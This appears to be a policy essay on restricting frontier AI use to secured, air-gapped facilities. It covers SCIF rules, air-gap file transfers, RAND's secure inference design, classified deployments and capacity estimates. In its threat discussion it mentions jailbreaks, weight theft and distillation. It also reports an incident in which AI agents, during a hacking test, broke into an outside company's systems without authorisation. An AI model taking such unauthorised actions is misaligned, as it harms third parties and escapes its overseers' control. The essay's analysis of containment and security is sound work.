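# Restricting Frontier AI Use to Secured Facilities: Feasibility, Leaks and Costs

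## What confining AI use to secured facilities would mean

Facility-only use of an AI model means that people may use it only inside a secured building whose computers have no connection to any outside network. Governments already handle their most closely held information this way. Someone who wanted a dangerous AI capability, such as the automated discovery of software flaws, would have to get into the building, leave their phone at the door and work at a terminal inside.

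Confining AI use to secured facilities has two less drastic alternatives. A developer can let people use the model over a network while filtering their requests and checking who they are. It can also focus on protecting the model file from theft while still serving remote users. How far these options overlap depends on how a model is stored and run.

### Weights, inference and dual use

Most of what a modern AI model can do comes from its weights, the numbers that training produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines weights as parameters that represent the strength of the connections in a neural network. After training, the weights are stored like any other data, and anyone who copies them and has enough suitable chips can run the model without the owner's involvement.

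Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. Frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, need large numbers of specialised chips for this. Most customers therefore send their requests over a network connection called an API and receive only the output, while the model's weights stay in the data centre. This arrangement lets the developer refuse a request, keep a record of it or close an account. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, permanently give up that control.

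One reason to restrict frontier AI, despite its usefulness, is that the skills needed to defend software are nearly the same as those needed to attack it. Both a programmer repairing a flaw and an intruder exploiting it must first find it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) attributes part of the problem to developers' heavy commercial investment in models that read and write code well, an ability that carries over directly to finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers also need no laboratory or radioactive material, which authorities could regulate. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give defenders a head start, compares offensive and defensive skills and finds heavy overlap. Automated penetration testing, in which a system probes a network for weak points, produces a list that defenders can use to make repairs and attackers can use to break in.

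The benefits have already been seen in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to approved security partners. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, Mozilla used the model in the first month to fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. A criminal who had run the same search first would have found much the same vulnerabilities.

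### Four arrangements for use

A developer that keeps its weights private has four broad choices about who uses the model and from where.

| Arrangement | Who may use the model | From where |
|---|---|---|
| Open remote use | Anyone who accepts the developer's terms | Anywhere with an internet connection |
| Remote use by vetted customers | People and organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Their own premises, over a network |
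| Facility-only use | People whom the facility's operator admits, including outsiders | Only inside a secured building with no outside network connection |
| No use outside the developer | The developer's own staff | Wherever the developer permits, which may include ordinary networked offices |

With open remote use, the developer does not choose its customers in advance, but it may still filter requests, train the model to refuse some of them and watch for abuse. Vetting customers reduces the number with access, sometimes sharply. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news item from May 2026, reported that 50 organisations had access to Mythos. It added that the White House opposed extending access to another 70, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had the computing power to serve them.

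The last two rows of the table describe different restrictions. Facility-only use limits where people can use a model, but those people may be government analysts, outside auditors or a company's engineers. A staff-only model is open only to the developer's employees, who may be able to reach it from an ordinary office computer. Staff-only use is also common. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wrote in 2026 that the best AI capabilities in the world are in undisclosed models available only to company staff, which it regards as a loophole in the government's testing and access.

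Real programmes mix these arrangements. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a sliding scale, from promoting access to denying it by default, with tighter limits as a model's cyber capabilities grow. Near the strict end, vetted researchers might work under supervision in a secure environment, or reach the model through a secured API, which needs no special building for the user. At the strictest end, only developers and governments would have access. The drawback, according to the study, is that attackers may obtain similar capabilities anyway, by stealing a model, building their own or waiting for open ones to improve, and defenders without access would then face them unprepared. Any case for facility-only use has to answer this objection, because fewer defenders can use a model in a building than over a network.

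### Guarding the weights is a separate decision

The four arrangements in the table don't determine how well the developer protects the weights. RAND, a US research institute, grades that protection from SL1, which is enough against amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to hold against the most capable states. A developer could in principle aim for any grade under any of the arrangements. OpenAI, for instance, sells broad access to GPT-6 Astra, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for the model's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights.

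Conversely, disconnecting a computer does not necessarily confine a capability. *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT paper, recommends running AI on isolated networks for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure so that they keep control of their data. A hospital could follow that advice with a downloaded open-weight model. This would make its patient records safer, but everyone else could still download the same model.

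The choice of arrangement affects how hard the weights are to guard. Serving millions of people takes many machines, and the weights have to be present wherever inference happens. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, warned in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024) that inference computers would probably far outnumber training computers and might get much weaker protection.

### Four threats

Theft of the weights is the most complete loss, because the thief gets the whole model and can run it without the developer's filters, customer checks or the facility's rules. Such a theft does not require exceptional hacking skill. *Take SCIFs* (Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, 2024) describes two leaks. Meta meant to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but the weights appeared on the forum 4chan a week after the announcement. In January 2024 a model from the French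 company Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of a business that had been given the full weights.

A user can misuse a model without taking its weights. Someone with access might ask for help with an attack, perhaps by lying about the purpose or by using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards. They might also be using a login stolen from an honest customer.

Dangerous outputs can leak even if every user means well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During the test, Astra also discovered and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers, but until a fix reaches users, a written description of such a flaw is valuable to an attacker wherever the model is. Developers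 can also train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers, a technique known as distillation, so a large enough collection of answers can pass on some of the model's ability even if the weights never leave the building.

Finally, the model may take harmful actions that nobody authorised. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. During a test of hacking skill, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. No malicious customer was involved. OpenAI now treats such behaviour as a separate route to severe harm, both during internal development and after release.

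The case for secured facilities depends on which arrangement stops which of these threats, and that is not obvious. A locked room might do little to keep an exploit from leaking, because the exploit may be short enough to memorize. An air gap, meaning no outside network connection, might or might not contain a model that is expert at breaking into computer systems. If the developer already checks identities and filters requests, it is unclear how much a secured facility adds against a malicious customer.

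### Where the proposal came from

The debate over confinement grew out of an older one among researchers about whether developers should release a model's code and weights or withhold them. In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued that developers had a third option, which was to let people use a model remotely without giving them a copy. The developer must then restrict what users do with the model and prevent them from undoing those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. OpenAI was already providing this kind of access to GPT-3, an early large language model, through its API. The obvious objection is that this concentrates power in whoever runs the service.

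Shevlane's approach has since become routine for frontier models, and governments have taken an interest in who gets access. In June 2026 a US directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's newest models. Anthropic responded by suspending access for all customers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. An API also cannot keep capabilities restricted for long, since open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

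*Take SCIFs* introduced secured rooms to the discussion for a narrow purpose, auditing models. A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room or building that the US government accredits for its most closely held intelligence. Giving auditors only an API protects the weights but makes audits shallow, because examining a model's internal workings requires access that an API normally withholds. Giving them the weights risks another leak like Mistral's. Volkov and his co-authors therefore proposed bringing auditors to the weights, in a room that allows full access inside and makes it hard to carry anything out. As a milder precaution, they suggested that people doing frontier AI research work only from stripped-down laptops with no USB ports or printer output, which would make copying data out much slower.

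They thought such rooms could be cheap for the security they provide, especially near universities and AI companies, but they gave no figures. In a footnote they asked whether the inconvenience would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent or by a factor of ten, and left the answer to later work. The proposal covered auditors and, with the laptops, some researchers. Ordinary customers could have kept using the same model remotely. Much of the later engineering work has concerned the machines that run the models rather than the rooms where people use them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for running models at SL5 and concludes that builders could start with proven technology. Because such a centre has limited connectivity and fixed software, RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

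Aschenbrenner's chapter, part of the book-length *Situational Awareness* of June 2024, went much further. He described a finished model as "a large file on a computer" and asked what would stop China from stealing it. He proposed a government-backed effort in which both training and inference would run in air-gapped data centres guarded like military bases, and every researcher would hold a security clearance and work in a SCIF. He wanted the same care for algorithmic secrets, the techniques behind a model, which he considered the more urgent problem at the time. He accepted that all this would slow research, but preferred an American lead that grew at 90 per cent of its former speed to one erased by spying. He said much less about customers, whom a literally air-gapped inference centre could not serve over the internet.

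Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast of imminent human-level AI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The argument for security doesn't depend on that forecast, since a model can be worth stealing well before it matches people at most work. The response so far has been partial and consists mostly of preparations. OpenAI now uses fingerprint scanners and air-gapped systems, Wilkins reported in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. A cross-industry task force of about 40 people is trying to make SL5 available to US developers within three years, one of its leaders said in the FAR.AI talk *Security*. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* on threats to AI data centres and gaps in their defences. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's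 Receipts*, a review of how the forecasts have fared, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

The question became practical on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's most capable broadly deployed model and the first to reach its "Critical" level for cyber capability. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still offered the model over the network, but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a smaller group of approved users.

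## How a classified computing facility works

The United States classifies information by how much its disclosure could harm national security. Disclosing Secret information could cause serious damage, and disclosing Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. Some intelligence also belongs to a compartment, a separately controlled category that usually protects a particular source or method of collection. Officials call this intelligence sensitive compartmented information, the "SCI" in SCIF.

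Only some classified work needs a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). SAME (2024), a society of military engineers, explains that ordinary Secret and Top Secret material can go in simpler rooms, for which the armed services and intelligence agencies keep their own standards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2010), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires in Intelligence Community Directive 705 that people process, store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only in an accredited SCIF.

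### The building

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center publishes the construction rules in its *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). Much of the work they require is ordinary construction done carefully. The suggested standard wall has metal or wooden studs, three layers of gypsum board, sound-absorbing fill, and sealant where it meets the slabs above and below. It must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, because sound or a person could pass over a wall that stopped at the ceiling tiles. Floors and ceilings must meet the same standard, and most vents larger than 96 square inches need steel bars or a grille. If a room holds classified material outside safes and has no fence or controlled building around it, builders add steel mesh or plywood to slow down a break-in.

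At the basic sound rating, someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but can't make out the words. Conference rooms with loudspeakers need a higher rating. These measures prevent accidental overhearing but, according to the specification, are not meant to defeat deliberate interception with technical equipment. Government teams search for listening devices separately.

Computers and cables also give off weak electrical and radio signals, which a nearby receiver can sometimes turn back into data. The government calls both this problem and the defences against it TEMPEST. A certified specialist reviews the plans for each SCIF and decides whether it needs shielding, such as foil inside the walls. The decision depends partly on how far the signals would travel before they reached ground that the government doesn't control.

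When the last person leaves, they arm the alarm. Its sensors must detect someone walking four steps at a normal pace in at least three out of four trials. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if the staff have locked everything in approved safes or if other layers of security surround the room. If material is in the open and the room lacks those layers, they must respond within five minutes. Fifteen minutes is reasonable for paper in a safe, since a burglar still has to open the safe. The guards secure the site until someone with SCI access arrives, normally within an hour, to look inside and find out what set off the alarm.

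During the day, the preferred way to control entry is to have a colleague recognise each person who comes in. An automated system must check two of three things: a badge, a PIN and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. The manufacturer must certify that the system will admit an unauthorised person no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

SCIFs outside the United States do not admit personal devices, but inside the country the official in charge may allow one after a risk assessment. A pocket calculator counts as low risk. A smartphone counts as high risk because it can record and transmit. The official may approve a smartphone only if the government or a contractor owns it and measures are in place to reduce the risk, so personally owned phones stay outside. Even hearing aids and other medical devices need a technical review.

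None of this disconnects a computer from the internet. The same specification discusses unclassified telephones and computers inside SCIFs at length, since staff often need both classified and unclassified equipment. It requires, for example, that a telephone not pick up the room's conversation while it is hung up, and that every cable be labeled with its use. An ordinary office computer can therefore be in the same room as a Top Secret terminal, provided that the two systems stay isolated from each other. Restricting an AI model to secured facilities would require the secured room and, as a separate decision, a system inside it with no outside connection.

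### Who approves it

Under ODNI's directive, the head of each intelligence agency, rather than a single national inspector, accredits that agency's SCIFs and may delegate the job to one named official. The accrediting official approves the design before construction starts. The room is inspected before it opens and at least every five years after that, and the site's own security officer checks it annually.

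Accrediting officials have discretion to accept an unusual wall or an extra guard patrol in place of a standard feature if they judge the protection to be equal. A real departure from the standard needs a waiver from the agency head or a second official, so that the person asking for an exception can't also grant it. Building above the standard also needs a waiver.

Common standards were meant to let agencies use one another's rooms. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010) quoted a requirement in the new detailed rules that every agency accept a SCIF accredited by any other. But a commentary published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, says that each agency's staff "default to suspicion and distrust" of the others. An AI company that built one SCIF for several agencies could not assume that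 all of them would accept it without argument. The commentary also argues that following the rules as a checklist is as likely to overprotect a facility as to underprotect it.

The standard could change before a secured AI facility planned today opens. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered that all SCIFs meet it by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expected that new shielding rules would require many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, to be completely rebuilt. In May 2026 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans. The 2021 specification remains in force while the centre prepares a revision. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), a property firm's advice to contractors, warns that existing facilities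 may still have to meet the new version.

### One building or many

A secured computer system can be confined to a single building, so that anyone who wants to use it has to go there. The access list and the number of desks then limit how many people can reach the data. Most people imagine this arrangement when they hear "air gap".

Most classified computing runs on closed networks, which are separate from the public internet but connect many secured rooms to each other. Encryption devices at each site scramble the traffic before it leaves, so that it can't be read as it crosses long-distance lines. A person in Virginia and a person in Germany can open the same file, each from inside a guarded room.

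The main US network for Secret information is SIPRNet. *Secret IP*, a Defense Department service description, calls it the department's largest command and control data network and lists connections from 56 kilobits to one gigabit a second, a range that covers both remote field units and large headquarters. Unofficial estimates give it about half a million users. Top Secret information, including SCI, travels on JWICS, which the Defense Intelligence Agency runs. According to MeriTalk, JWICS started in the 1990s as a video link between the agency's headquarters and the Pentagon, and now has hundreds of thousands of users. Federal News Network says it has more than one million. Both figures are very large for a Top Secret network, and they may differ because the two outlets are counting different things, such as accounts and regular users.

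Convenience explains some of that growth. JWICS started out serving military intelligence, but in 2019 the agency's deputy director, Suzanne White, said people had begun to treat it as "the daily system" rather than switch back and forth between it and SIPRNet. *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*, from the Department of War (the current name of the Defense Department), reports her remark.

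Every new site also adds a place where someone could get in. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) defines an access point as any physical or logical connection through which a user can reach the network. Auditors returned to six Army, Navy and Air Force bases to check whether officials had fixed problems with the safeguards at these points that earlier reports had identified. A carelessly run room at one base on SIPRNet can expose another base's files, whereas an isolated building has only one set of doors and one local staff to audit.

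For frontier AI, the difference between a closed network and facility-only use matters more than how the facility is built. A developer could put a model on a closed network and truthfully say that nobody can reach it from the internet, yet hundreds of thousands of people might be able to reach it through that network. Facility-only use would keep the number far smaller and would require every user to travel to a facility.

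### Classified clouds

Agencies increasingly rent classified computing from commercial cloud companies. The Defense Department grades cloud services by "impact level", and Impact Level 6 covers information up to Secret. The provider must keep the equipment separate from its public cloud, in government-approved facilities, and the people who run it need clearances. Customers connect through SIPRNet. To the user it works much like an ordinary cloud service, with shared machines and software controls that keep customers' data separate.

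Top Secret clouds fall outside that scale. The CIA already provides commercial cloud services to other intelligence agencies, but civilian departments have had fewer options. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) ordered a report within 90 days on how to give those departments cloud capacity at Secret, Top Secret and the more restricted levels, in coordination with a separate plan for advanced computing for AI.

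A classified cloud is a closed network with a data centre attached. Attackers cannot reach it through the internet, which is a large security gain, but it is less like a locked room than the word "classified" suggests.

### Need to know

With so many people on one network, the government can't rely only on controlling entry. A clearance is an official finding, after an investigation, that a person may be given classified information up to some level, but it doesn't entitle them to any particular document. Under the executive order on classified information, they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning they require the specific information for an authorised government task.

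The person who holds the information or manages the programme usually decides whether someone needs access to it. For SCI, the person seeking access must also first receive a formal briefing on the compartment and its rules. A submarine analyst's Top Secret clearance is therefore not enough to justify showing them a file on a human source in another country.

A SCIF enforces need to know through compartmented areas, which are rooms or zones within the larger facility. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center describes three kinds. In the least strict, people can read and process compartmented material at a workstation. If others in the room lack access, staff turn the screen away from the door or fit a privacy filter. The second kind has enough soundproofing for conversation. In the strictest, people may also store the material, and everyone who can come and go freely must have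 been briefed on every compartment kept there. Visitors may enter only after staff have put away whatever they aren't cleared to see, and a fully briefed person must watch each visitor throughout.

On a network, permission settings enforce need-to-know the way separate rooms do in a building. They are cheaper than rooms but much easier to get wrong. An administrator who gives a whole department access to a folder has in effect decided that everyone in it needs to know the contents, and nobody may review that decision for years. Administrators are also under pressure to grant broad access, because analysts who can't see one another's files miss connections between them. Several of the largest leaks came from people using network access they had properly received.

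### One file in

Even an isolated system needs new data and software, so people carry files across the air gap. The specification for SCIFs requires each facility to have procedures for storage media that enter or leave, and refers to a separate directive on information systems for the details. Agencies write their own procedures, but the steps are usually similar.

Suppose an analyst in an isolated facility wants a software package from the internet. The analyst sends a request to someone whom the facility has authorised to move data. That person decides whether the analyst needs the package and whether its source is trustworthy, then downloads it on an outside computer and scans it for malicious code, often with more than one scanner. For documents, some systems also rebuild the file in a simpler form, without macros or other embedded programs. Software can't be stripped in this way because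 it needs its code to work. Scanners are best at recognising attacks that someone has seen before, so a new one hidden in the package might get through, and the facility's main protection against it is the earlier decision about whether to trust the source.

Staff then have to move the file onto the classified system. The low-technology method is to write it to a blank write-once disc, carry the disc inside, scan it again and copy the file. After a disc has been in a classified machine, staff normally treat it as classified and either store or destroy it. USB sticks are riskier because a computer can write to them as easily as read from them, so a facility may disable its USB ports.

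A facility that imports a lot of data can use a data diode, which is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. A common design has a light source on the outside and a light sensor on the inside, with nothing to send a signal back, so software faults can't reverse the flow. But the inside computer also can't report that part of a file is missing, so the sender has to transmit extra data or repeat the whole file. Strictly speaking, a system with a diode no longer has an air gap, though nothing can leave through the diode.

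Finally, the facility records who brought the file in, when and why. It may also record a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The log helps investigators afterwards, but it prevents very little unless someone is reading it at the time.

### One file out

Sending a file out is harder than bringing one in, because the facility has to be sure the file contains nothing secret. Suppose the analyst has written a two-page unclassified summary for a colleague in an ordinary office.

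The analyst first states the file's classification, which requires judgement. Software then searches for code names and other telltale words, and for hidden content such as deleted text or the cropped part of a picture. Converting the document to plain text removes most of the hidden content.

A second person then reads the whole summary. This reviewer has to catch problems that a word search will miss, such as two harmless facts that together reveal a source, and needs enough time and knowledge of the subject to do so. If the reviewer approves, someone copies the summary to a blank disc, labels it, logs the transfer and takes the disc out of the facility.

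Where two networks exchange information constantly, agencies automate some of the transfers with a cross-domain solution, which is hardware and software that pass data between systems of different classification according to fixed rules. It works best on data with a rigid format. For example, a filter can check that each message in a stream of ship positions contains a latitude, a longitude and a time, and reject anything else. It can check much less in free text. The June 2026 White House memorandum makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for testing these products and, through an interagency committee, for setting their requirements.

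Human review also gets weaker as files get bigger. A reviewer can read two pages carefully but not a large database or a long program, so for those the reviewer checks samples, relies on the filters or refuses the transfer. An AI model can write thousands of lines of code in an afternoon, and if all of it had to go through this process, the reviewers would quickly become the facility's bottleneck.

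### Documents, conversations and trusted people

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says its specification is meant to protect SCI from signal leaks, accidental observation and disclosure to unauthorised people, and to detect break-ins. The physical measures are aimed mainly at outsiders and offer only weak protection against a colleague inside the room. A privacy filter, for example, prevents a passing glance but won't stop someone who is determined to look. The system guards against colleagues by investigating them beforehand and keeping the group small. A compartmented room with a dozen people still meets the second condition, but a network with hundreds of thousands of users does not, so it has to compensate with permission settings and monitoring.

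The facility is also designed to protect secrets that exist before anyone walks in. A classified document has a marking and someone responsible for deciding who may read it, but an AI model's answer has neither when it first appears. If a user asks for a way into a power company's network and the model finds one, the user is the first person to see dangerous new information, and the reviewer at the exit may not recognise it.

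## Running a frontier model inside a closed facility

A trained model does not need the internet to produce an answer. Once engineers have loaded its weights and the software to run them onto enough chips, the model works in a sealed building much as it does in a commercial data centre. US agencies already run frontier models on classified networks. It is less certain whether a closed centre could resist attacks by the most capable states, or whether the model would be useful enough without internet access.

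### RAND's design

In August 2026 RAND published the most developed proposal so far, for a facility it calls a secure inference data center. The facility would run finished models but not train them. RAND's target is SL5, the highest level on its security scale.

The design first divides the system into partitions so that a break-in at one point does not expose everything. For example, if separate computers receive requests and hold the weights, an intruder who takes over the first group must still get through a narrow connection to reach the second. RAND uses data diodes to make connections one-way, and it wants formal verification of the rules by which partitions exchange data. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a component follows its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The proof does not rule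 out mistakes in the specification itself. Engineers have traditionally managed such proofs only for small components, which is one reason RAND wants each part to have as few features as possible.

An archive could sit behind a single inbound diode because it never has to send anything out, but an inference centre also needs an outbound path for the model's answers. Stolen weights or a dangerous answer could leave by that path, so diodes can't solve the whole problem. They still help, because the defenders know exactly which path to watch.

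*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 talk by Comer (of RAND) and Young, gives more of the reasoning and appears to come from the same line of work. It describes how they tried to secure an AI data centre against a hostile state. They listed each step in the centre's work, removed every step and feature they could do without, and set rules for the parts that controlled the rest. They ended up with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what anyone may bring in. They also accepted that the service would be slow to respond and sometimes unavailable. They saw little promise in adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre. If they are right, a developer can't expect to reach the top grade by upgrading its existing buildings.

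RAND judges that the individual parts are proven technology and that builders could start now. It recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so nobody has yet shown that the parts work together at full scale, or how long verifying them would take.

RAND's short list of suitable uses includes national security, pilot projects and emergency response. Emergency response is a slightly odd choice if the service is as intermittent as Comer and Young allow, but it might make sense for a model that an agency keeps in reserve for a crisis, when commercial networks may be down or compromised.

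### What already runs on closed systems

Existing classified deployments are less strict than RAND's design, but they show that the basic arrangement works. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud with no internet connection in May 2024, about 14 months after the model's public release. Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work, in June 2025.

The best-documented case is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. It opened in 2024 and spent its first year on unclassified science before the laboratory moved it to a classified network. In August 2025 the laboratory announced that Venado was running o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for work such as studying how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, share the machine.

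When Los Alamos made its announcement, which called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, o3 had been public for four months and its successor, GPT-5, had been out for three weeks. The original agreement, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, was for o1 "or another o-series model". A lag of a few months is tolerable for plutonium research but matters more in cyber defence, where an attacker may be using the newer model.

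Los Alamos hasn't published its number of users. OpenAI says the national laboratories have about 15,000 scientists in total, but many of them work outside Los Alamos and have no access to Venado. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes two more supercomputers planned for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision.

Putting models on the military's classified networks is a much bigger project. Anthropic did it first, through the software company Palantir. The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight other companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the Secret tier, and an "Impact Level 7", which DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified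 AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes as covering top-secret work. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight were already authorised to operate on those networks and which were still waiting.

The 1.3 million users in the announcement are users of GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. That number had risen to almost 1.7 million by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The department has not given a figure for classified use.

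GenAI.mil still gives some idea of how long approval can take, because approval for unclassified work ought to be easier than for classified work. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the platform on 9 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). By June, it expected to launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). ChatGPT went live on the platform on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its ordinary customers.

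Replacing a model that people already depend on takes months too. The Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic in late February 2026. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again rely on one model, since the leading company can change from month to month. Switching models that readily is hard to reconcile with RAND's fixed software. A centre that takes a year to approve each change will be secure, but its model will often be a year out of date.

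These deployments also differ from facility-only use in who controls the model. OpenAI's contract with the department is for a cloud service with OpenAI's own safeguards. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says that it will run and update the classifiers, which check requests and answers for forbidden uses, and that OpenAI engineers with clearances will work alongside the government. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, cannot use the service unless they sign a new agreement. A developer can maintain this supervision on a classified cloud if enough of its staff have clearances. In a centre with fixed software and almost nobody on site, it would have to settle most of the safeguards before the centre was sealed.

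### Chips and desks

How big would a closed facility have to be? The following example is hypothetical, apart from the size of Venado.

Suppose 1,000 people each use 10 million tokens a day. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so each person uses about 7.5 million words a day, around 60 times what someone could read in a working day. Usage this high is plausible only if most users are running agents, which read files, write code and test it without anyone reading every line.

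Together they use 10 billion tokens a day, or about 116,000 a second. If Venado did nothing else, each of its 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips would have to handle about 45 tokens a second.

That demand is modest. If each copy of a large model takes up 16 chips, Venado could hold 160 copies, and each would have to handle about 720 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per answer, each copy would be working on 14 or 15 answers at once, fewer than the software that runs these models routinely handles. The estimate is conservative because it treats every token as one the model writes, while much of an agent's work is reading, which chips do faster.

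Throughput varies widely with the model and the chip, so the table shows three assumed speeds, first with the work spread over 24 hours and then with all of it done in an eight-hour day.

| Assumed tokens per second, per chip | Chips needed if work runs around the clock | Chips needed if all work falls in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 2,300 | about 6,900 |
| 200 | about 580 | about 1,700 |
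| 1,000 | about 120 | about 350 |

A closed facility can't rent extra capacity for a busy afternoon as a commercial customer can, so it has to own enough chips for its peak or make people wait. The slow, queued service that Comer and Young accept would help, since agents could work overnight on jobs people set up during the day.

At the middle speed, 1,000 very heavy users need between a quarter and two-thirds as many chips as one existing government supercomputer contains. They also need 1,000 secured desks, or 500 if they work in two shifts, and each desk has to be in an accredited room that its user can travel to. A facility with 50 desks and two shifts would need only about 60 chips running around the clock, so a single building will usually run out of desks before it runs out of chips.

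A closed network already has desks in secured rooms all over the world, but it would be short of chips. If 200,000 people on such a network used the model as heavily as in the example, they would need about 116,000 chips at the middle speed, as many as in 45 Venado supercomputers. Most of them would use it far less, at least at first. But to give agents to everyone on its classified networks, the government would still have to buy a very large number of chips, which it couldn't then use for unclassified work.

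### What the model loses when it is cut off

The first drawback of a closed facility is that the model lacks current information. A model's knowledge stops at some point in its training, and commercial products make up for this by searching the web. Inside a closed facility, the model can look up only what staff have brought in. Someone checking a program for flaws, for example, could not use the model to find out whether the program's makers had fixed one last week.

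Losing internet access hampers agents more than chatbots. A programming agent downloads packages, reads their documentation and tries things out on online services. A facility can keep its own copies of popular packages, but each update has to go through the transfer procedure, with its approvals and scans. When the agent needs something the facility hasn't copied, it has to wait for a person to bring it in.

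Facility-only use suits tasks whose materials can be brought into the building and whose answers can wait, but it makes some other tasks impossible. A facility can bring in a web browser's source code and have a model look for flaws in it, so the kind of work Mozilla did with Mythos could in principle be done there. But the model could not monitor a hospital's live network. The hospital would have to send in copies of its records and configurations, and an intruder might have moved on by the time someone carried the advice back out.

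An anonymous official told Vincent that, using a personal Claude subscription at home, they could finish in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That comparison is one person's estimate. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, where they had no API, could not build agents, and could not give the model access to email. The War Department, however, says that staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. The official and the department may mean different things by "agent", since many products use the word for a chatbot with saved instructions. Still, if an unclassified platform can feel this restricted, a closed facility is unlikely to feel less so.

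Working in a closed facility limits some tasks more than others. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that much of the department's work consists of preparing briefing papers, filling out rigid forms and formatting talking points. A model can do all of that from documents already on the network, so her enthusiasm for the classified agreements is easy to understand. But people write talking points with models that nobody proposes to confine to a closed facility. The capabilities that might justify such a facility, such as finding and exploiting flaws across large systems, are among those that gain most from tools and connections.

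### Keeping the model in

Isolating a model makes it less useful but easier to contain, and containment became a practical concern in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The following month, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI had opened its GPT-5.6 models to government customers, weeks after one of its advanced models took part in the attack.

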